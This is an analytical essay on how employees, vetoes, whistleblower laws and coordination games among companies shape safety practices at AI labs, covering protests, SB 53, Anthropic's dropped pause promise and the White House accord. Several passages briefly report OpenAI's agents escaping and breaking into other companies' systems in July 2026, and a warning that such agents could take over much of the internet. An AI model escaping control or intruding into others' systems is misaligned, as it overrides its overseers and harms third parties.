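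One former employee has won a smaller concession. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts and published her employment agreement, which barred her from disparaging the company for the rest of her life. DeepMind now intends to amend such clauses, including those in existing agreements. The change matters for the norm of speaking openly about risk. It also fits the bargaining account, because changing a clause costs a company much less than giving up a government contract, and defending the clause in public would have been embarrassing.

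### Comparing the cases

The figures for the 2026 letter assume that the split between the two companies stayed the same as the total grew.

| Case | Number involved | Total staff | Share | Demand | Outcome | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000–4,000 signers | About 85,000 | 3.5–4.7% | Drop the contract | Google did not renew it and made a weapons pledge | Google removed the pledge in under seven years |
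| OpenAI, November 2023 | 700–740 signers | About 770 | 91–96% | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Altman returned and most of the directors left | He was still chief executive in late 2026 |
| Google, Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | About 50 people dismissed | About 180,000 | Under 0.1% | End the contract | Google kept it | No concession |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | About 860 signers | About 190,000 | Under 0.5% | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Google signed two months later | No binding concession |
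| OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | About 140 signers | About 4,500 | About 3% | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI signed at once, then tightened the surveillance terms | Too early to tell |

Similar shares of employees protested at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2026, but the results were quite different. Larger protests do not always win larger concessions. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, far more than had opposed Maven. Belfield credits them with helping to end forced arbitration, which required full-time employees to settle disputes with the company outside court.

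Famous cases are also a biased sample. In 2018, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' work with American immigration and border agencies, without clear success, and few people remember them. Google had also ignored a large petition about its dealings with the Department of Homeland Security before Turner began campaigning. Suppose 100 groups of employees make demands and five succeed. If journalists write about all five successes and only five of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 50% instead of 5%.

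There is also some bias in the other direction, because managers sometimes expect staff to object and drop a plan before anyone writes a letter. Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in 2026, which Turner attributes to an internal ethics review. The reviewers may have had the earlier protests in mind, but outsiders can't tell.

In most of these disputes, employees objected to a specific customer, which makes it easy to say what the company should stop doing. None of the disputes was about testing a model or delaying its launch. Staff who want a launch delayed would also have to agree on how long the delay should last and which test results should end it. Managers could split such a group by offering a shorter delay.

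### If AI does more of the labs' work

A threat to leave works only while a lab needs its employees, and labs are handing more work to AI agents. Laura Nolan thinks layoffs have already weakened tech workers, and that companies now believe AI may be able to replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts have made it harder to organise the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven. The union's supporters in London want to organise now, before companies can say that researchers are replaceable too.

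In the formula, automation lowers L, the cost of losing each person. If agents could take over four-fifths of a departing engineer's work, losing her would cost $200,000 instead of $1 million. The break-even number in the second row of the first table would then rise from 100 engineers to 500.

The few people who direct the agents might gain leverage for a while. If 20 people supervise work that once took 1,000, losing five of them could stop much of it. An interruption also does more damage when rivals are improving their models quickly. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, although she did not think one was close. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, which suggests that its researchers are still hard to replace, even if engineers elsewhere at Google are not.

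That leverage would fade if agents learned to supervise one another. Employees who have it now could try to use it to get commitments that managers can't later withdraw on their own, such as a contractual right to refuse certain projects. The Maven signers got a pledge on a website, which Google could delete without asking them.

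## When a handful is enough because of rank, veto or outside help

Everyone in the coordination models has the same influence, and in the bargaining formula an employee counts for more only if losing her would hurt the lab more. In a real lab, some people, who may be a tiny share of the staff, can change a practice because others follow their lead, a release needs their approval, or they can bring in outsiders.

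### A ruling that changed what seemed normal

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Five of the nine justices were enough to decide the case. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied whether the ruling changed people's own opinions or only their beliefs about what other Americans thought.

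The research team surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. After the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling, people thought more Americans supported such marriages, but their own views stayed the same. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by members of the team, adds that this was true of both liberals and conservatives.

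Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the ruling, on more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that experts thought a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling saw more public support for same-sex marriage and became more favourable to it themselves. The evidence on personal attitudes is mixed, but the survey is probably the better guide because it followed people through a real decision. In Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggested that opinions are harder to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones.

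The survey could not separate the effect of the ruling from the effect of the celebrations that followed it, but a later ruling helps to do so. In 2022, the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against majority public opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues found in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* that people's estimates of public support for legal abortion then rose by about two percentage points. They think heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling caused the rise. People seem to judge what is normal partly by how others react to a decision.

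If a lab's chief executive announced that launches would wait for the safety team's approval, staff might conclude that their colleagues now accepted delays. The executives who signed the July 2026 statement may have had this kind of effect. But if product managers complained loudly on the company's internal chat, staff might conclude the opposite.

The threshold version of Wyse and Foxall's equation gives a rough estimate of how much a leader could help. With an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of five points, the committed share needed is 13%, or 520 people in a lab of 4,000. If an announcement made everyone overestimate the share of colleagues speaking up by two percentage points, the committed share needed would fall to 11%, or 440 people. If they overestimated it by ten points, 2.8% would be enough, or about 110 people. A shift as small as the one after the abortion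 ruling would therefore help only a little, though the estimates of staff who know and trust their leader might shift further.

How people react to a decision may also depend on who makes it. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage themselves. According to Inverse, bias had been falling in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court's ruling, but it rose afterwards. Eric Hehman, who worked on the research, could not explain the backlash from the data and suspected that it had since faded. A lab's board might meet similar resentment if it imposed a testing rule on product teams that had no part in choosing it.

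### When a release needs approval

A veto can work without changing anyone's mind. If a model cannot launch without a safety team's approval, a team of four can stop the launch as surely as a team of 400, although the larger team could test the model more thoroughly.

The number of people who must object to stop a release depends on the voting rule. If a majority of a four-person committee has to approve each release, two members can block it. If releases go ahead unless a majority votes for a delay, stopping one takes three members.

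At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to delay a launch. Peters, of The Verge, named four members in September 2024. If the committee decided by majority, three directors could have held back a model that thousands of employees had worked on. However, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, so its members may struggle to object to a problem that executives have missed or played down.

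Below the board, OpenAI's safety staff can only advise, because the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI's policy does bar leadership from releasing a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. But the people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient may be the same people who want to launch the model.

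Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on most Risk Reports. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust's few members can therefore make it harder for executives to rely on a weak assessment, although a critical review would not by itself stop a launch.

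Some directors also have backing from outside the company. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general rule out considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. A director who wanted to delay a model could therefore point out that lost revenue was not a valid reason to release it.

A veto works only if other people respect it. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Even a veto that everyone respects may not change the underlying norm. Engineers who think a test is pointless can do the minimum needed to pass it, and may drop it once it is no longer required.

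### One former employee and 13 signers

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in earned equity. In May, Vox reported on the terms OpenAI imposed on departing employees. In response to the coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

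The law gave Kokotajlo little protection, but OpenAI lost little by backing down. A reporter could also quote the contract, and readers could judge it for themselves. A former employee's claim that a model was too dangerous to release would be much harder to check.

The victory changed one company's rules but did not settle the matter elsewhere, as Sofia Liguori's contract with Google DeepMind showed more than two years later.

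In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with boards and regulators.

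Thirteen people could not have shifted norms among the staff of either company by themselves. But if they could interest legislators, who have power over the companies, they did not need a quarter of their colleagues to agree with them.

### What whistleblower law now covers

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities, and from using contracts to prevent those disclosures.

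According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their reports, and tell the board about the reports every quarter. One of these employees can therefore bring a concern to the directors' attention without persuading a manager.

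The law has large gaps. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and an engineer may find it hard to show that a new risk is that large. The fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, although a dismissed employee can also sue for damages. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

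The 13 signers did not win this law by themselves. A large coalition, including labour groups and Anthropic, supported the bill, which needed majorities in both houses of the legislature. The signers probably helped by describing a specific problem that legislators could fix.

New York's existing whistleblower law is broader than California's in some ways, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a serious danger to the public, even if no one has broken the law and only one person is at risk. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that in September the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to submit complaints anonymously. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures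 and report incidents quickly.

In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger is not illegal. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass them.

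None of these laws makes it safe to seek every kind of outside help. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to journalists or to the independent organisations that test models.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why that could matter. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told they were fired over how they had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' escape in July. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said all three had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

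*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), takes the researchers' side. It relays Balesni's claim that OpenAI had lost trust in them for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right. The three researchers feared that their firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

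### When a company takes power back

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it and moved its work to other research groups.

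In September 2024, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had broken up the team and transferred its seven employees elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The number of people at OpenAI who cared about the mission may not have changed, but the seven no longer shared a manager or a common task.

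OpenAI may also have dissolved a third team, Preparedness, though the company denies it. Goryachev (2026) notes in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* that OpenAI had hired the team's leader from Anthropic only five months earlier.

Breaking up a team does not always weaken safety work. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, notes that OpenAI was integrating safety work across its research and product teams. Specialists may influence a model more if they work alongside the people building it. But the first two cases show how easily executives can remove a small group's budget or separate position without having to persuade the rest of the staff.

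### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered how much such a group could do with very little support. In his scenario, a company is rushing to build powerful AI and pays only lip service to the risks, but ten employees take seriously the danger that its models will act against people's intentions.

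Shlegeris assumed that the company let employees start projects without much permission and gave the ten employees perhaps 3% of its computing power. The company would have to find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. They could build complicated safeguards for their own use, but anything they asked of other teams would have to be very simple. If a safeguard slowed someone else's work, the company would remove it. Shlegeris still thought that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk, especially if researchers outside the company designed safeguards for them that needed few resources.

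Several readers thought this was too optimistic. Zac said that Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources such employees would have. Rohin estimated that ten people in a lab with 1,000 researchers would get 0.3% of the computing power, less than their 1% share of the researchers, because the company would value other projects more. In a lab with 100,000 AI chips, the ten would have 300 instead of 3,000.

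Rohin's main objection was that almost every useful safeguard takes up other people's time, if only because the safety team has to ask them for information. One possible exception was a system that checks the company's own use of its models after the fact, since engineers would not have to wait for it. Rohin also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, though a well-chosen group might. A reader who had argued for the 3% figure agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

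The disagreement over computing power matters less than it seems, because Rohin thought even 0.3% was enough for useful safety work. The ten people are limited mainly by how much inconvenience their colleagues will accept. The scenario is therefore a poor model for delaying a launch, which inconveniences almost everyone, but a more promising one for adding a monitoring tool that also catches faults customers would complain about.

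### Which changes can last

Gains made by a handful of employees are safest when managers cannot undo them alone. Executives can quickly cancel a team's budget. A company has to rewrite its policy to drop a published commitment, but that may be only a small obstacle, since Anthropic replaced its original pause commitment less than two and a half years after making it. A company would need help from legislators or the courts to remove the protections in SB 53.

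The law can also strengthen an internal rule. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and to publish a justification for any material change. If a few employees got the safety team's approval written into the framework as a requirement, executives would find it harder to skip that step quietly, though they could still change the framework openly.

Temporary power can have a lasting effect if people form a habit before it ends. Suppose a safety team has a veto for 17 months, about as long as the Mission Alignment team existed, and uses it to require a new test at every launch. With a launch every two months, engineers would run the test eight times. In the best-response model with a memory of 12, an engineer would then remember eight launches with the test and four without. She would keep running it after the veto ended if she valued it as much as the old practice.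 If she valued it half as much, she would be undecided, and one more launch under the veto would have kept her testing.

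## Why a norm among competing companies follows different arithmetic

A lab can adopt a safety norm and still have rivals that ignore it. If there are five leading companies, each makes up 20% of the population, so reaching the best-response model's tipping point of 24.2% would take two of them. But the model may not apply to companies, because people in it gain by matching whoever they meet, while a company may gain by doing the opposite of its rivals, for example by launching an AI system while they are still testing theirs.

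A few committed companies can lead the rest to adopt a practice if each company gains by adopting it once enough others have, which game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by not adopting the practice, no matter how many others do, so no minority is large enough without penalties or some way of checking what everyone does.

### Two games for five companies

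Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing safety test results costs a company 3 units of profit in staff time and bad press. Publishing also earns the company 2 units for each rival that does the same, because customers and regulators can then compare results and favour the companies that publish them. A company that doesn't publish gets 0.

| Number of rivals that publish | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
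|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the company publishes | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score if it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the five companies wants to publish first. If only one commits to publishing, the others won't follow, because each would lose 1 by doing so. But if two commit, each of the other three gains by publishing, and soon all five do.

The number of committed companies needed can depend on a single rival. Suppose one uncommitted company could publish at a cost of 1 instead of 3, perhaps because it already writes up its results for internal use. It would join even if only one company had committed, and the other three would then join those two.

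Suppose the companies are deciding whether to delay a powerful model to give safety researchers more time. Each company that delays loses 5 in sales. Its delay also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to every company, including the one that delays.

| Number of rivals that delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the company delays | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score if it launches | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

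A company that delays gets the same score as a company that publishes in the first table, and the two games differ only in what a holdout gets. A company that keeps its test results secret misses the benefits of publishing, but one that launches early still gets the extra safety from its rivals' delays. Launching early therefore scores 3 more than delaying, whatever the others do. If all five companies launch early for this reason, each scores 0, although each would have scored 5 if all had delayed.

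Two committed companies would delay and lose 1 each, while the other three would launch and score 4 each. Even four committed companies would not persuade the fifth, which would score 8 by launching and 5 by joining them. An outside authority could make delaying the better choice by setting a penalty of more than 3 for launching early. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that launched early, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

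The companies could also promise to delay only for as long as all the others do. If one then launched, the rest would launch too, and everyone would score 0. This promise turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided the companies can see what their rivals are doing. Suppose the scores are monthly and the delay lasts a year. A company that keeps its promise scores 60 in total, while one that cheats scores 8 a month until the others notice. Cheating earns a higher total only if it stays hidden for eight months or more. In reality, a much shorter time might be enough, because a company that gained a few months' lead in AI might never lose it.

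### Which norms belong to which game

Publishing test results looks like an assurance game if holdouts lose something by staying silent. Hiring is one way this could happen. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive asks candidates who join because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to think well of his company's influence, and he gives no figures. Still, the mechanism is plausible for a practice that candidates can check from outside, and it needs only a few people whom a rival badly wants to hire.

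Delaying a powerful model looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 likewise described the pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow".

But companies do sometimes stop alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems that month, OpenAI paused its training, according to Axios. The second table assumes that a disaster would hurt every company equally. If launching too early also exposed a company to an average loss of 4 from lawsuits and lost customers, it would do better to delay even if no other company did. The prisoner's dilemma fits best where the harm would fall on the whole world, or where executives doubt it will happen at all.

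Testing before release falls somewhere in between. A quick test costs little and may catch faults that customers would complain about, but a three-month test effectively delays the release. The same norm can therefore start out as an assurance game and become a prisoner's dilemma as models grow more dangerous and harder to test.

The type of game also affects how much a committed minority of employees can achieve across the industry. Suppose each of the five companies has 4,000 employees, and 2,000 of the 20,000 are committed to a practice that staff can adopt for themselves. If the committed employees are spread evenly, they make up 10% of each company, too few to tip any of them in the best-response model. If they all work at two companies, with 1,000 at each, they make up 25% of each, just enough to tip both. The other three companies would then follow in the assurance game above, but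 not in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How frontier safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies are the clearest case of a safety practice spreading between AI companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024.

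Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more signed afterward. In 2025 the nonprofit METR counted 12 companies with a published policy.

This is roughly what an assurance game would produce, with a few large companies going first and others joining once the practice looked normal. But governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example may have mattered less than the company believes. At least eight of the 20 signers had not published a policy when METR made its count, which suggests that companies found it easier to sign a promise with no penalty than to keep it.

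A newer count would be weaker evidence of the norm, because some places now legally require the rest of the companies to publish safety frameworks, as a few chose to do in 2023. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

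Companies have copied the form of these policies more than their content. Anthropic says some companies now use classifiers similar to its own, programs that block requests and answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. But a company can publish a policy without promising anything burdensome. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded eight AI companies on safety in December 2025, most of them had a published policy. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

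### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding promise in its first policy, which was to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In the new policy, Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", in which the least careful developers set the pace and a company that stops alone can no longer do safety research.

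Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. The tests were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies to act.

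Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards loosely, but it said that would have defeated the purpose.

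Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its remaining promises to delay depend on having a clear lead or on its competitors having strong safeguards. They resemble the mutual promise that turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but Anthropic can easily escape them. The promise about safeguards applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has them, so one careless or secretive rival cancels it. Neither promise applies in a close race against such a rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

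Under the policy, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A promise like this could help good practices spread where companies gain by keeping up with one another.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. This loss of trust matters because a conditional promise works only if rivals believe it. Until February, Anthropic had been something like a committed minority of one. It gave up its commitment before it was tested, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

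Anthropic's reasoning still fits the second table, where a company that delays alone scores −3 and persuades nobody. On those numbers, replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one is sensible. The weakness is that the conditions leave Anthropic to judge both its own lead and its rivals' safeguards.

### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, a little over three months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. On 12 September its chief executive, Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that escaped from OpenAI could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought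 slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two, which could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
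- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. This step requires the least sacrifice from a company acting alone, and it provides the checks that any later agreement would need. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, all responded favourably the same day. They gave up little by supporting the plan, because it did not require any company to slow down alone.

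In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could improve itself by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Such a law could supply the penalty that voluntary promises lack. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

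By then, an agreement between the companies faced a challenge under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. If the court accepts this, a company will be free to slow down alone, which leaves it worst off in the second table, but not to make the agreement that would make slowing down viable.

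The plaintiffs also cited the July employee statement as an early sign of coordination. Employees who organise across companies may therefore create a legal problem for their employers, even when they address their request to the government.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one to begin work. Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because such powerful companies could use it to stifle competition. His concern is reasonable, since an agreement to delay dangerous models could also be a cover for keeping prices high. A waiver limited to safety tests and launch dates, with officials present at the discussions, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

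### Audit dates without penalties

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The list does not include Amazon or Microsoft, which had both signed the Seoul commitments.

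The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates. By the end of 2026, each company should have its own staff monitoring its models' safety, an outside auditor, and a public schedule for introducing technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, it should have basic in-house rules for those safeguards. It will also try to have a committee of independent directors meet by then to check whether it is keeping its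 promises.

The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, but a voluntary accord carries no fine for breaking one. In the delay game, even certain detection has no effect if the penalty is zero.

The accord may do more for norms that resemble the assurance game. If only one company lets in auditors, it risks looking worse than rivals that nobody has inspected. If six companies do it by the same date, none of them has to go first. The state laws also deal with publishing and reporting. So by December 2026, American rules and agreements mostly covered practices that companies could adopt together without losing much, and largely left each company to decide whether to delay a powerful model.

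### Whom the rules would protect

Critics suspect that leading companies ask for rules to hold back their competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Such a requirement helps a company that has already paid for its testing, because its rivals then have to pay too, and a start-up may find the cost harder to bear.

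Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's own staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

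Other companies have made a related complaint about restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition, and that a failure in one of those models could do widespread damage. Outside researchers can also examine open models and find faults that the developer missed. Many of the signers would profit from open models, so both sides have commercial interests.

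Anthropic had already written in its February policy that any system for reviewing developers' safety should try to avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other leading companies. This answers part of Karpf's criticism, which applies more strongly to evaluators a company invites and can dismiss than to those the law requires. A limit on the pace of progress would bind the leading companies first, but it could also make them harder to overtake.

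Anthropic's gain from a rule is not good evidence against the rule, because early adopters in an assurance game always benefit when others join them. It matters more whether the rule would still bind Anthropic when following it hurts the company. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which gives critics a good reason to want such rules written into law and enforced by someone else.

### Chinese developers and open models

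Chinese companies add to the number of developers whose choices matter, and American employees, recruits and courts have little influence over them. The norm of publishing a safety policy does partly extend to them. One of them, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, though it was not among the 12 companies METR counted as having a policy.

For a practice such as publishing test results, adding developers doesn't necessarily raise the number of committed companies needed. In the first table, a company gains by publishing as soon as two rivals do. If two Chinese companies with the same costs and benefits joined the original five, two committed companies would still be enough to get the rest to publish, even though they would be 29% of the industry instead of 40%. But if customers and regulators in China ignored the results, the Chinese companies would have less reason to publish.

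The benefit of delay depends much more on what outsiders do. With the numbers in the second table, three companies could gain by agreeing to delay, because each would score 1 instead of 0 even if the other two launched. But a delay would add less safety if a developer outside the agreement were about to release a similar model. If one company's delay were then worth only 1 instead of 2 to every company, including itself, all five would score 0 by delaying together, the same as if they all launched. They would need a sixth company to gain from an agreement.

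Open-weight models make this harder, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Axios, American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, and Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.

The size of that gap limits how long the leading companies could wait. A three-month delay would leave them with most of a nine-month lead over the nearest developer outside an agreement, but would use up all of a three-month lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants to combine slower development with controls on exports to China. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model to catch up more cheaply. The 235 companies defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and Willison notes that Anthropic says it has never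 called for a ban on open-weight models.

Controls might preserve the gap for a while, but they give a Chinese company no reason to delay its own models. Getting it to delay would take an agreement between governments, and they have made only a small start. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. A hotline doesn't commit either country to slow down, or let either check what the other is training.
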